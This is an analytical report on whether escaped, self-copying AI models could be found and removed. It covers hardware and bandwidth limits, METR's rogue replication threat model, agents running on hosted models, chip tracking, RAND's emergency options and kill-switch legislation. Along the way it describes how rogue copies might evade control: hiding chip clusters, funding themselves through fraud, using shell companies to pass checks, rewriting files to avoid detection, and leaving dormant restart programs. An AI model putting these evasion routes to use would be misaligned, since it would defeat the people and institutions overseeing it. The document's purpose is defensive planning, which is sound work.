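Another reply is that escaped AIs could do harm without keeping pace with the strongest models, as new variants of Mirai still do. An AI company's stronger model makes a hospital with outdated software safer only if somebody uses it to protect the hospital. Escaped AIs whose abilities stayed the same would gradually lose access to well-defended targets, but they could still get into neglected ones for many years.

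The argument that escaped AIs would fall behind is a fairly convincing reason to doubt that they would take over the world, at least while their abilities are close to human, but a much weaker reason to tolerate them. It also depends on people continuing to hunt them, and poor surveillance hurt both the screwworm and malaria campaigns after cases became rare.

Suppression would be easiest to accept if the copies depended on a kind of machine that defenders could find and treat repeatedly, as lamprey larvae depend on streams. Even then, governments should keep paying for research into eradication. If suppression cost $1 billion a year, ending the need for it would be worth $25 billion at a 4 percent discount rate. Research that raised the chance of successful eradication from zero to 10 percent would therefore be worth $2.5 billion, less the cost of the attempt.

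## Whether hardware needs make AI copies easier to remove

AI copies are much more limited than ordinary malware in which machines they can run on. A copy needs gigabytes of memory, a fast enough processor and a connection that can carry its weights. Sceptics argue that AI models are too large to move around efficiently and that enough computing power would be hard to find, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Watkins, an expert interviewed by Live Science, said it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate. If the sceptics are right, defenders would have far fewer machines to search than they had with Conficker.

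### How long a copy takes to move

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, so a 20-megabit-per-second connection could send more than 6,000 copies every second. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) each, is a 13.5-gigabyte file, about 36 million times the size of Slammer.

| File | Size | Time at 20 megabits a second | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
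| Slammer | 376 bytes | 0.15 milliseconds | Under a microsecond |
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 11 seconds |
| 744 billion parameters at 8 bits | 744 GB | 3.4 days | 10 minutes |
| 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 5 TB | 23 days | 67 minutes |

The slower speed is typical of a modest home connection, and the faster one is ordinary inside a data centre. The sizes come from multiplying the number of parameters by the bits used to store each one, which works well for large models. For example, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26.5 billion parameters at 8 bits should take up 26.5 gigabytes by this method, and its actual size is about 26.8 gigabytes, or 1 percent more, according to DreamFoundries' *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it MLX 8-bit*.

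A large model's size is a serious obstacle to copying it between homes but a minor one between data centres. For small models on cheap hardware, the slow processor gives defenders more time than the file size does. The 9-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman tested would transfer in half an hour at 4 bits per parameter, but they estimate that setting up inference on a television box would take more than a day.

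### Data-centre chips

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has to read its weights from memory for each one. Its writing speed therefore can't exceed the speed of the memory divided by the size of the weights. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it could write at most about 250 tokens a second for one user with the 27-billion-parameter model.

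Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so their owners have good reason to watch them. A cloud company that rents them out knows which account is using each one. It can switch off a server within seconds, whatever software is running on it, and search its other servers for similar activity.

However, owners do not always watch their servers closely. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed servers used for AI work for about seven months, often to mine cryptocurrency. An AI copy could be harder to spot than a cryptocurrency miner, because the server's legitimate users might be running the same open-weight model.

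The most capable models could run in the fewest places. A model with 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits would need the memory of at least 63 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, connected by very fast links. Few organisations have such a cluster to spare, so defenders could contact most of the possible hosts directly. Watkins's doubts about Mythos are reasonable for this kind of model, but they have little bearing on models that fit on one chip.

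### Consumer machines

A gaming computer can run a small model well. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, and reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second from that memory. At that speed, the model could write 1,000 tokens in about 13 seconds. Data-centre chips have a bigger advantage when serving many users at once, which a copy trying to break into one machine doesn't need to do.

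The owner of a gaming computer that was running a copy of the AI might notice slow games, a noisy fan or a higher electricity bill. A graphics card that draws 450 watts day and night uses about 324 kilowatt-hours a month, more than a third of what an average American household uses. A copy that ran only while the owner slept would use much less electricity and would probably escape notice for longer.

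Microsoft and Apple can send updates to most of the world's personal computers, so defenders would not have to rely on owners to delete the copies. An update that deleted them would come closer to reaching almost every host in one action than any measure available in other habitats. It would miss computers with updates switched off, and it would have to leave alone copies of the same model that people had installed deliberately.

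### Cheap devices that share a model

Cheap devices are much weaker hosts. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes giving a 1-billion-parameter model three rules and a list of three devices on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's test of an older model is weak evidence about the best models of that size, but a model that makes such mistakes with household lights is unlikely to be able to break into other computers.

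Devices can share a larger, more capable model, but it runs very slowly. Zhou and Freeman ran the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes. They estimated that at that speed the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new host.

A botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the model in this way. But their combined output would equal that of only about 40 H100s, Tom's Hardware reports. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, a criminal could get the same output for about $1 million a year. An AI population would therefore gain little computing power from cheap devices, whose main attraction is that so few people look after them.

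Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years" even at the fastest set-up time. That total is correct, but it overstates the obstacle because the copies would share the work. If set-up were the only delay and each group of 15 boxes made another every 71 to 150 hours, one group would become about 133,000 after 17 doublings, which would take 50 to 106 days.

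The same article calls the network traffic "very easy to detect". This is probably true when a whole model moves between homes, but less so when one model is split across them. At 4 bits per weight, each of the 15 boxes would need less than a gigabyte of weights, less data than an evening of video. If each box held successive layers of the model and passed on a few thousand numbers for each token, generating text would use a few kilobytes a second, a tiny fraction of a video stream. Reading long documents would use more.

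The pattern of network traffic may be a better sign of AI copies than its volume. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions connections between machines that do not normally communicate, and notes that a worm that spreads faster is harder to hide. Only internet providers are well placed to see such connections.

| Habitat | Time to write 1,000 tokens | Who could see the copies | Who could stop them |
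|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | At least 4 seconds on one H100 | Cloud companies and server owners | The same companies, by switching off servers |
| Consumer machines | At least 13 seconds on an RTX 4090 | Owners and security software | Microsoft or Apple, by update; owners |
| Cheap devices | About 43 minutes across 15 boxes | Internet providers | Internet providers, by quarantine |

### METR's case that chips are obtainable

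AI copies might not need to hijack machines if they could earn money to rent or buy them. METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024 and found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

METR's revenue estimate starts from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to trick a company into sending them money. METR calculated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of this market. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in reported American losses in 2023, and 5 percent of that is $145 million. METR's figure is plausible if unreported losses and losses in other countries together are at least as large as the reported American losses.

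With $200 million a year, a population of AI agents could rent about 7,600 H100s at $3 an hour, which would have 190 times the output of a Kimwolf-sized botnet. Cloud companies might refuse a customer with no legal identity, but METR thought shell companies could get past basic checks. The agents could also buy gaming graphics cards in shops. METR estimated that these cards accounted for about 10 percent of the world's computing power for inference.

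METR then considered whether the authorities could shut such a population down. It suggested that the agents might spread their chips over many small, hidden clusters. After speaking to specialists, METR concluded that the agents could probably hide most of these clusters if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

Electricity use might not reveal these clusters. Forty H100s and their servers draw about 50 kilowatts, roughly as much as 40 American homes, but a small factory can use that much. People may provide better clues, because somebody has to rent the building, accept the deliveries and replace broken parts, and investigators can question that person or offer a reward. Money from fraud on this scale also has to pass through banks, and victims report the fraud to the police.

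Buying hardware would also slow the population's growth. Suppose a hidden cluster of 40 chips costs $1.5 million and earns $3 million a year after expenses. It could pay for a new cluster every six months, so the population would shrink if the average cluster survived less than that. Police can work at that speed, but they could not keep up with copies that doubled every hour. Renting would allow much faster growth, because 40 chips would cost less than $90,000 a month, but the rental company could cut the copies off as soon as it found them.

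METR's researchers disagreed about how large such a population would become. Its size depends heavily on how good the agents are at fraud and at avoiding investigators, and tests of file copying provide little evidence about either skill. The models that Black and colleagues tested were better at obtaining computing power than at keeping it, but keeping it matters more for surviving a removal campaign.

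METR makes a strong case that copies could find enough chips. Its conclusion about hidden clusters is less certain, because it assumes that agents would apply the methods for hiding them competently for years. Human criminals know these methods too, and investigators have often caught them because of a single mistake, such as the PayPal payments that exposed Rapper Bot. Identical copies might all make the same mistake.

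### Agents on rented models

Some agents can copy themselves without moving any model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, describes agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a computer. A small set of text files defines each agent, and a model such as Claude or GPT, run by the company that developed it, generates the agent's output. To reproduce, the agent only has to copy its text files to another computer, download OpenClaw there and connect to a model.

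The agent's files might take up 100 kilobytes, which a 20-megabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 0.04 seconds. Almost any cheap server could host the agent. The argument from scarce hardware therefore fails for these files, which are the part that spreads, but applies strongly to the model. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that weights are hard to steal, partly because they are so large and some companies have begun to guard against theft.

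The company that runs the model can see much more than a botnet investigator can. The model has no information about the agent beyond what each request contains, so the agent has to keep sending its instructions and memories to the company. The company could search its records for text from a known agent and cancel every account that had sent it. An agent could avoid an exact match by rewriting its files. The company would then have to look for suspicious behaviour, such as accounts that act around the clock and keep setting up new servers, but many lawful automated services also do this.

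Payment also limits how many copies can share an account. TechRadar describes an agent that steals access to commercial models, though an agent could also pay for access by selling services on a freelancing site. Suppose each copy uses two million tokens a day at $5 per million. One copy on a stolen account would add $10 a day to the owner's bill, which the owner may overlook, but a thousand copies would add $10,000 a day, which would be much harder to miss.

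Cutting off the agents would stop them almost immediately but would not remove them. Their files would remain on servers, and a small program could try other companies until one accepted it. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions Moltbunker, a project that promised to let agents run on systems no human directly controls. eggsyntax thinks Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but also thinks a working project like it could plausibly appear within a year.

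Such an agent could also switch to an open-weight model on its own server. It would then need as much hardware as any other copy that runs its own weights, but it might be less capable, because a few companies still own the best models. Defenders should therefore use the time after a cut-off to find the servers and delete the files, rather than assume the agent is gone because it has stopped acting.

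### Smaller models and better chips

The advantage that hardware needs give defenders is shrinking because newer models can do the same work with fewer parameters. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B replicated more often than Qwen3.5-122B, a model more than four times its size. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 13.5 gigabytes instead of 61, which is small enough for a gaming card. If Zhou and Freeman are right that models with 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, the number of parameters needed for that level of skill will have fallen by a factor of 25.

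Some models also use only part of their weights for each token. The Gemma 4 model on the television boxes has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion at a time. It needs as much memory as other models of its size but much less processing, so it suits consumer machines with plenty of memory and slow processors.

Developers and manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep moving AI onto everyday devices. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* advertises tools for running agents on people's own devices. TechRadar reports that newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment contain chips designed to run small models. A camera that recognises faces may not have enough memory to run a language model, but the shortfall is shrinking.

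Suppose that a reliable replicator needs 27 billion parameters today and that the number halves every year. After three years it would need 3.4 billion, which take up 1.7 gigabytes at 4 bits each. One television box with 4 gigabytes of memory could then hold the whole model, so disconnecting one box in a group of 15 would no longer stop the rest. Defenders might also have to search hundreds of millions of homes instead of a few thousand data centres.

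The most capable future models would presumably still need data centres. Hardware therefore gives defenders a lasting advantage against the strongest models, but only a temporary one against models at any fixed level of ability. A model confined to data centres when it escapes could also wait, or download a smaller model with similar skills a year or two later.

Better hardware is not necessarily easier to infect. Michael Bailey told Engadget that even rogue agents would find it difficult to break into well-secured devices. An escaped model benefits from a device's extra memory only if it can break in, so manufacturers could offset some of the added risk from more memory by making new devices more secure than old ones.

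### Customer checks and chip tracking

Governments could also make suitable hardware harder to use anonymously. The case for controlling chips is stronger because safeguards in open-weight models are easy to remove. Chris Canal said that in his company's work with FAR.AI, a safety research group, "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

Governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. These checks could keep some escaped copies from renting chips, and investigators could use the records to link a suspicious account to others.

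However, an AI agent could easily apply for an account many times. If each check caught 90 percent of false identities and the outcomes were independent, an agent that applied ten times would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.9^10). Checks would work much better if companies shared the details of rejected applicants, because each failure would then make the next attempt harder. Checks would not stop an agent from using hijacked machines or stolen accounts, because the real owners had already passed them.

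Tracking where chips are would help defenders find hidden clusters. A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips.

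That bill is meant to stop smuggling, and a chip's location alone doesn't show what it is running or for whom. Its main value against escaped AI would be an inventory of chips. Officials could compare the chips manufacturers had sold with those that known companies said they operated, and look for the rest. This could expose the hidden clusters METR describes, but not copies running on chips in an ordinary company's data centre.

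Manufacturers could go further and build chips that stop working unless somebody renews a digital licence every few weeks. If a cluster's owner could not explain who was using it, officials could let its licence lapse without having to find the building. But the system would give whoever controlled the licences power over much of the world's AI, and anyone who stole the keys used to sign licences could keep rogue clusters running or shut down legitimate ones.

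None of these controls would reach the chips people already own. Older data-centre chips lack the necessary security features, and gaming cards and personal computers change hands without records. If consumer cards still supply about 10 percent of inference power, as METR estimated, even perfect control of data centres would leave a lot of hardware that copies could run on. A growing population can recover even if only 2 percent of it survives in a refuge, so controls on data-centre chips would need to be combined with updates for personal computers and quarantine for household devices.

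## Emergency measures against a globally spread AI

Updates and quarantine could take weeks or years to reach most infected machines. If escaped copies had spread around the world and were about to cause a catastrophe, a government might consider faster and much more destructive measures. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and software designed to fight the AI. Vermeer chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he was concerned that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

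The AI he has in mind is far more capable than any that researchers have seen replicate. It threatens people on a large scale, has access to important physical systems and may be able to survive without human maintenance.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces a voltage in wires and other conductors on the ground. The pulse has a maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. That voltage can destroy small components connected to the conductor.

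A larger bomb hardly increases this maximum, and the explosion has to be less than 100 kilometres up to reach it. From that height the pulse can cover more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. At the same rate, covering all the world's land would take 1,500. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

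Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so the same conductor would pick up only 50 volts. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, and Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage a real pulse would do without setting one off. A drive in a drawer would probably survive with its stored weights intact, because it has no power and no long wires.

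Power grids would be much more vulnerable because their cables are so long. People could lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, while some of its copies kept running on backup power. Other nuclear states might also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and his case is convincing. If defenders knew which data centres held the copies, cutting the power there would do far less damage.

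### Shutting down the internet

The internet consists of many networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. A few very large operators form its backbone, and if they all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and Vermeer expects monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

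The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to control. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all 13 stopped working, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the answers had expired. Vermeer's main objection is that a clever AI could use numerical addresses directly. Even simple malware can do this, since the Slammer worm chose numerical addresses at random and never looked up a name.

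Defenders could also cut physical links. More than 1,000 exchange points connect the internet's networks, and undersea cables carry over 99 percent of the traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

Slower connections would hinder some AI copies more than others. A 27-billion-parameter model that takes an hour and a half to transfer over a home connection would take about six days at a hundredth of the speed. An agent made up of 100 kilobytes of text files would transfer in four seconds at that reduced speed, though it would stop working if it couldn't reach the company that runs its model. A model split across television boxes in different homes would probably stop working too. Copies with their own weights could keep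 spreading inside a company's network, as Guan and colleagues' worm did without any internet access.

Vermeer points out that none of these measures would remove the AI, and that people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Losing the internet could therefore cancel much of the benefit. In the earlier example, defenders needed about 134 days to reduce 10,000 copies to one. If a shutdown cut both the growth rate and the removal rate by 90 percent, the reproduction number would still be 0.77, but the same reduction would take more than three and a half years. A shutdown helps only if it slows the copies more than the defenders.

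### Software that fights software

Vermeer considers two kinds of self-spreading program. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would occupy as many machines as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter would have to be good enough at hacking to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and he doubts that both are possible at once. Limits that kept it safe might make it too weak. The hunter's main advantage is that defenders could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it could steal.

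The nearest precedent is Welchia, a worm that an unknown programmer released in August 2003 to remove another worm, Blaster. Blaster had begun spreading through a flaw in Windows about a week earlier and made many computers restart repeatedly. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. It cleaned many machines, but the traffic it generated while searching for more disrupted check-in at Air Canada and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Blaster was still circulating the following year.

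Ideally, Vermeer would give digital vermin a kill switch. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but that did not prevent the damage in its first days. A switch that people could use at any time would be better, although Vermeer warns that the rogue AI might discover it and use it against the vermin.

Welchia also had an easier task because Blaster left open the flaw it had used to infect machines. Conficker temporarily closed the flaw it had used, which kept other worms out. If AI copies secured the machines they captured, a program sent to remove them would need another way in. The FBI's court-approved removal of Qakbot was safer than Welchia because its uninstaller did not copy itself from machine to machine, but the FBI needed control of the botnet's command channel.

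Biologists have more experience using one self-copying thing to fight another. In 1935, Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles whose larvae damage sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they multiplied and spread across northern Australia, where their poison kills native animals that try to eat them.

Other releases have worked very well. A moth from Argentina, released in 1926, destroyed most of the prickly pear cactus that had overrun about 24 million hectares of Australia. Unlike the toad, it eats almost nothing but its target. Yet prickly pear survives in Australia at low levels, so even this success did not eradicate the cactus. When the same moth reached Florida in 1989, it began to attack native cacti.

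A hunter program would face a similar trade-off. If it could reproduce only on machines that held a rogue copy, it would become rare along with its target and might die out before the last copies did. If it could reproduce on any machine, it could keep searching, but defenders would have a second infestation to remove. For finding the last copies, searches that people controlled from outside would be safer than a program that spread by itself.

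### What RAND left out

Vermeer deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing networks into isolated parts. He also excluded attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He writes that these options are probably critical to an overall strategy.

His conclusion that existing tools may not work therefore applies to sudden worldwide action by one country, and does not show that a coordinated campaign would fail. No single worldwide action could have removed smallpox either. Several of his objections also assume an AI clever enough to rebuild routes or defeat a hunter program, so they apply less to a population of weaker copies.

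Vermeer recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, as did the participants in RAND's crisis exercise who wanted a private channel to China. With such plans, defenders could divide networks into isolated parts and clean one at a time. Each part would resemble an island, because copies could not return while defenders searched it. The danger would come when defenders reconnected the parts. If they cleaned 100 parts and each had a 1 percent chance of still containing a copy, the chance that all were clean would be only 37 percent (0.99^100). It would be safer to reconnect a few parts at a time and watch them before adding more.

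Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out a framework that includes some of these local measures. He had reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so the two works are not fully independent. He sorts responses to a hostile AI into three classes:

- Class 0 affects at most one data centre, for instance by isolating particular systems.
- Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
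- Class 2 shuts down power and other critical infrastructure, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Each step stays in force until defenders verify that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, and copies on household devices might not depend on it.

His framework separates containing an AI from neutralising it. If officials restored the networks while copies survived, the AI could spread again. He describes an AI that hides pieces of its weights on household devices and leaves a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when it finds reports that the emergency is ending. Because of such risks, he would use hunter programs after containment, rather than rely on them to stop the initial spread. But a hunter that spreads over the internet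 could not do so during a shutdown, so defenders would have to install it separately in each isolated part of the network.

An expensive shutdown also creates pressure to stop searching early. Suppose the shutdown costs $40 billion a day, the AI's return would cost $1 trillion, and there is initially a 50 percent chance that a copy survives. Defenders search once a day, and each search has a 30 percent chance of finding a surviving copy if one exists. Under the rule that weighs the cost of another search against its benefit, they should end the shutdown after six empty searches, when there is still about an 11 percent chance that a copy remains. If the shutdown cost half as much, they should end it after eight empty searches, when the chance is about 5 percent.

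This supports Gruetzemacher's proposal to prepare food supplies, medicine production and power systems for a shutdown. He argues that leaders would be more willing to order one if they expected the harm to be manageable. They could also keep it in place for longer.

### Government plans

Governments have planned less for removing escaped AI than for stopping models that companies still control. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the government would have no switch of its own. Orders would have to be proportionate, so a company might first have to reduce a model's computing power. The company would also have to preserve the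 weights, so even a complete shutdown would not eradicate the model.

The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. It could work well against agents that depend on such a model but would do nothing to copies that carry their own weights. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately to solve cyber intrusions. He is probably right about copies that carry their own weights, but less so about agents that depend on a hosted model.

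The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November.

The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction. Its examples include stolen models and failures in critical infrastructure, but not a model that copies itself. Raunak and Cihon presented it in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

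China put AI security in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to *The Strategist*, an Australian policy publication. China's guidelines define levels of severity and a four-phase response. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) mainly covers businesses whose AI systems make mistakes or stop working.

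Britain's government includes loss of control in an AI risk register, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When a member of parliament asked how departments coordinate their preparations for it, another minister referred to research by the AI Security Institute, Parallel Parliament records. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to have emergency powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models.

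These plans would all depend on officials learning of an escape in time. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. A separate bill would give them seven, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). A population that doubled every three days would grow fivefold in seven days and 32-fold in 15.
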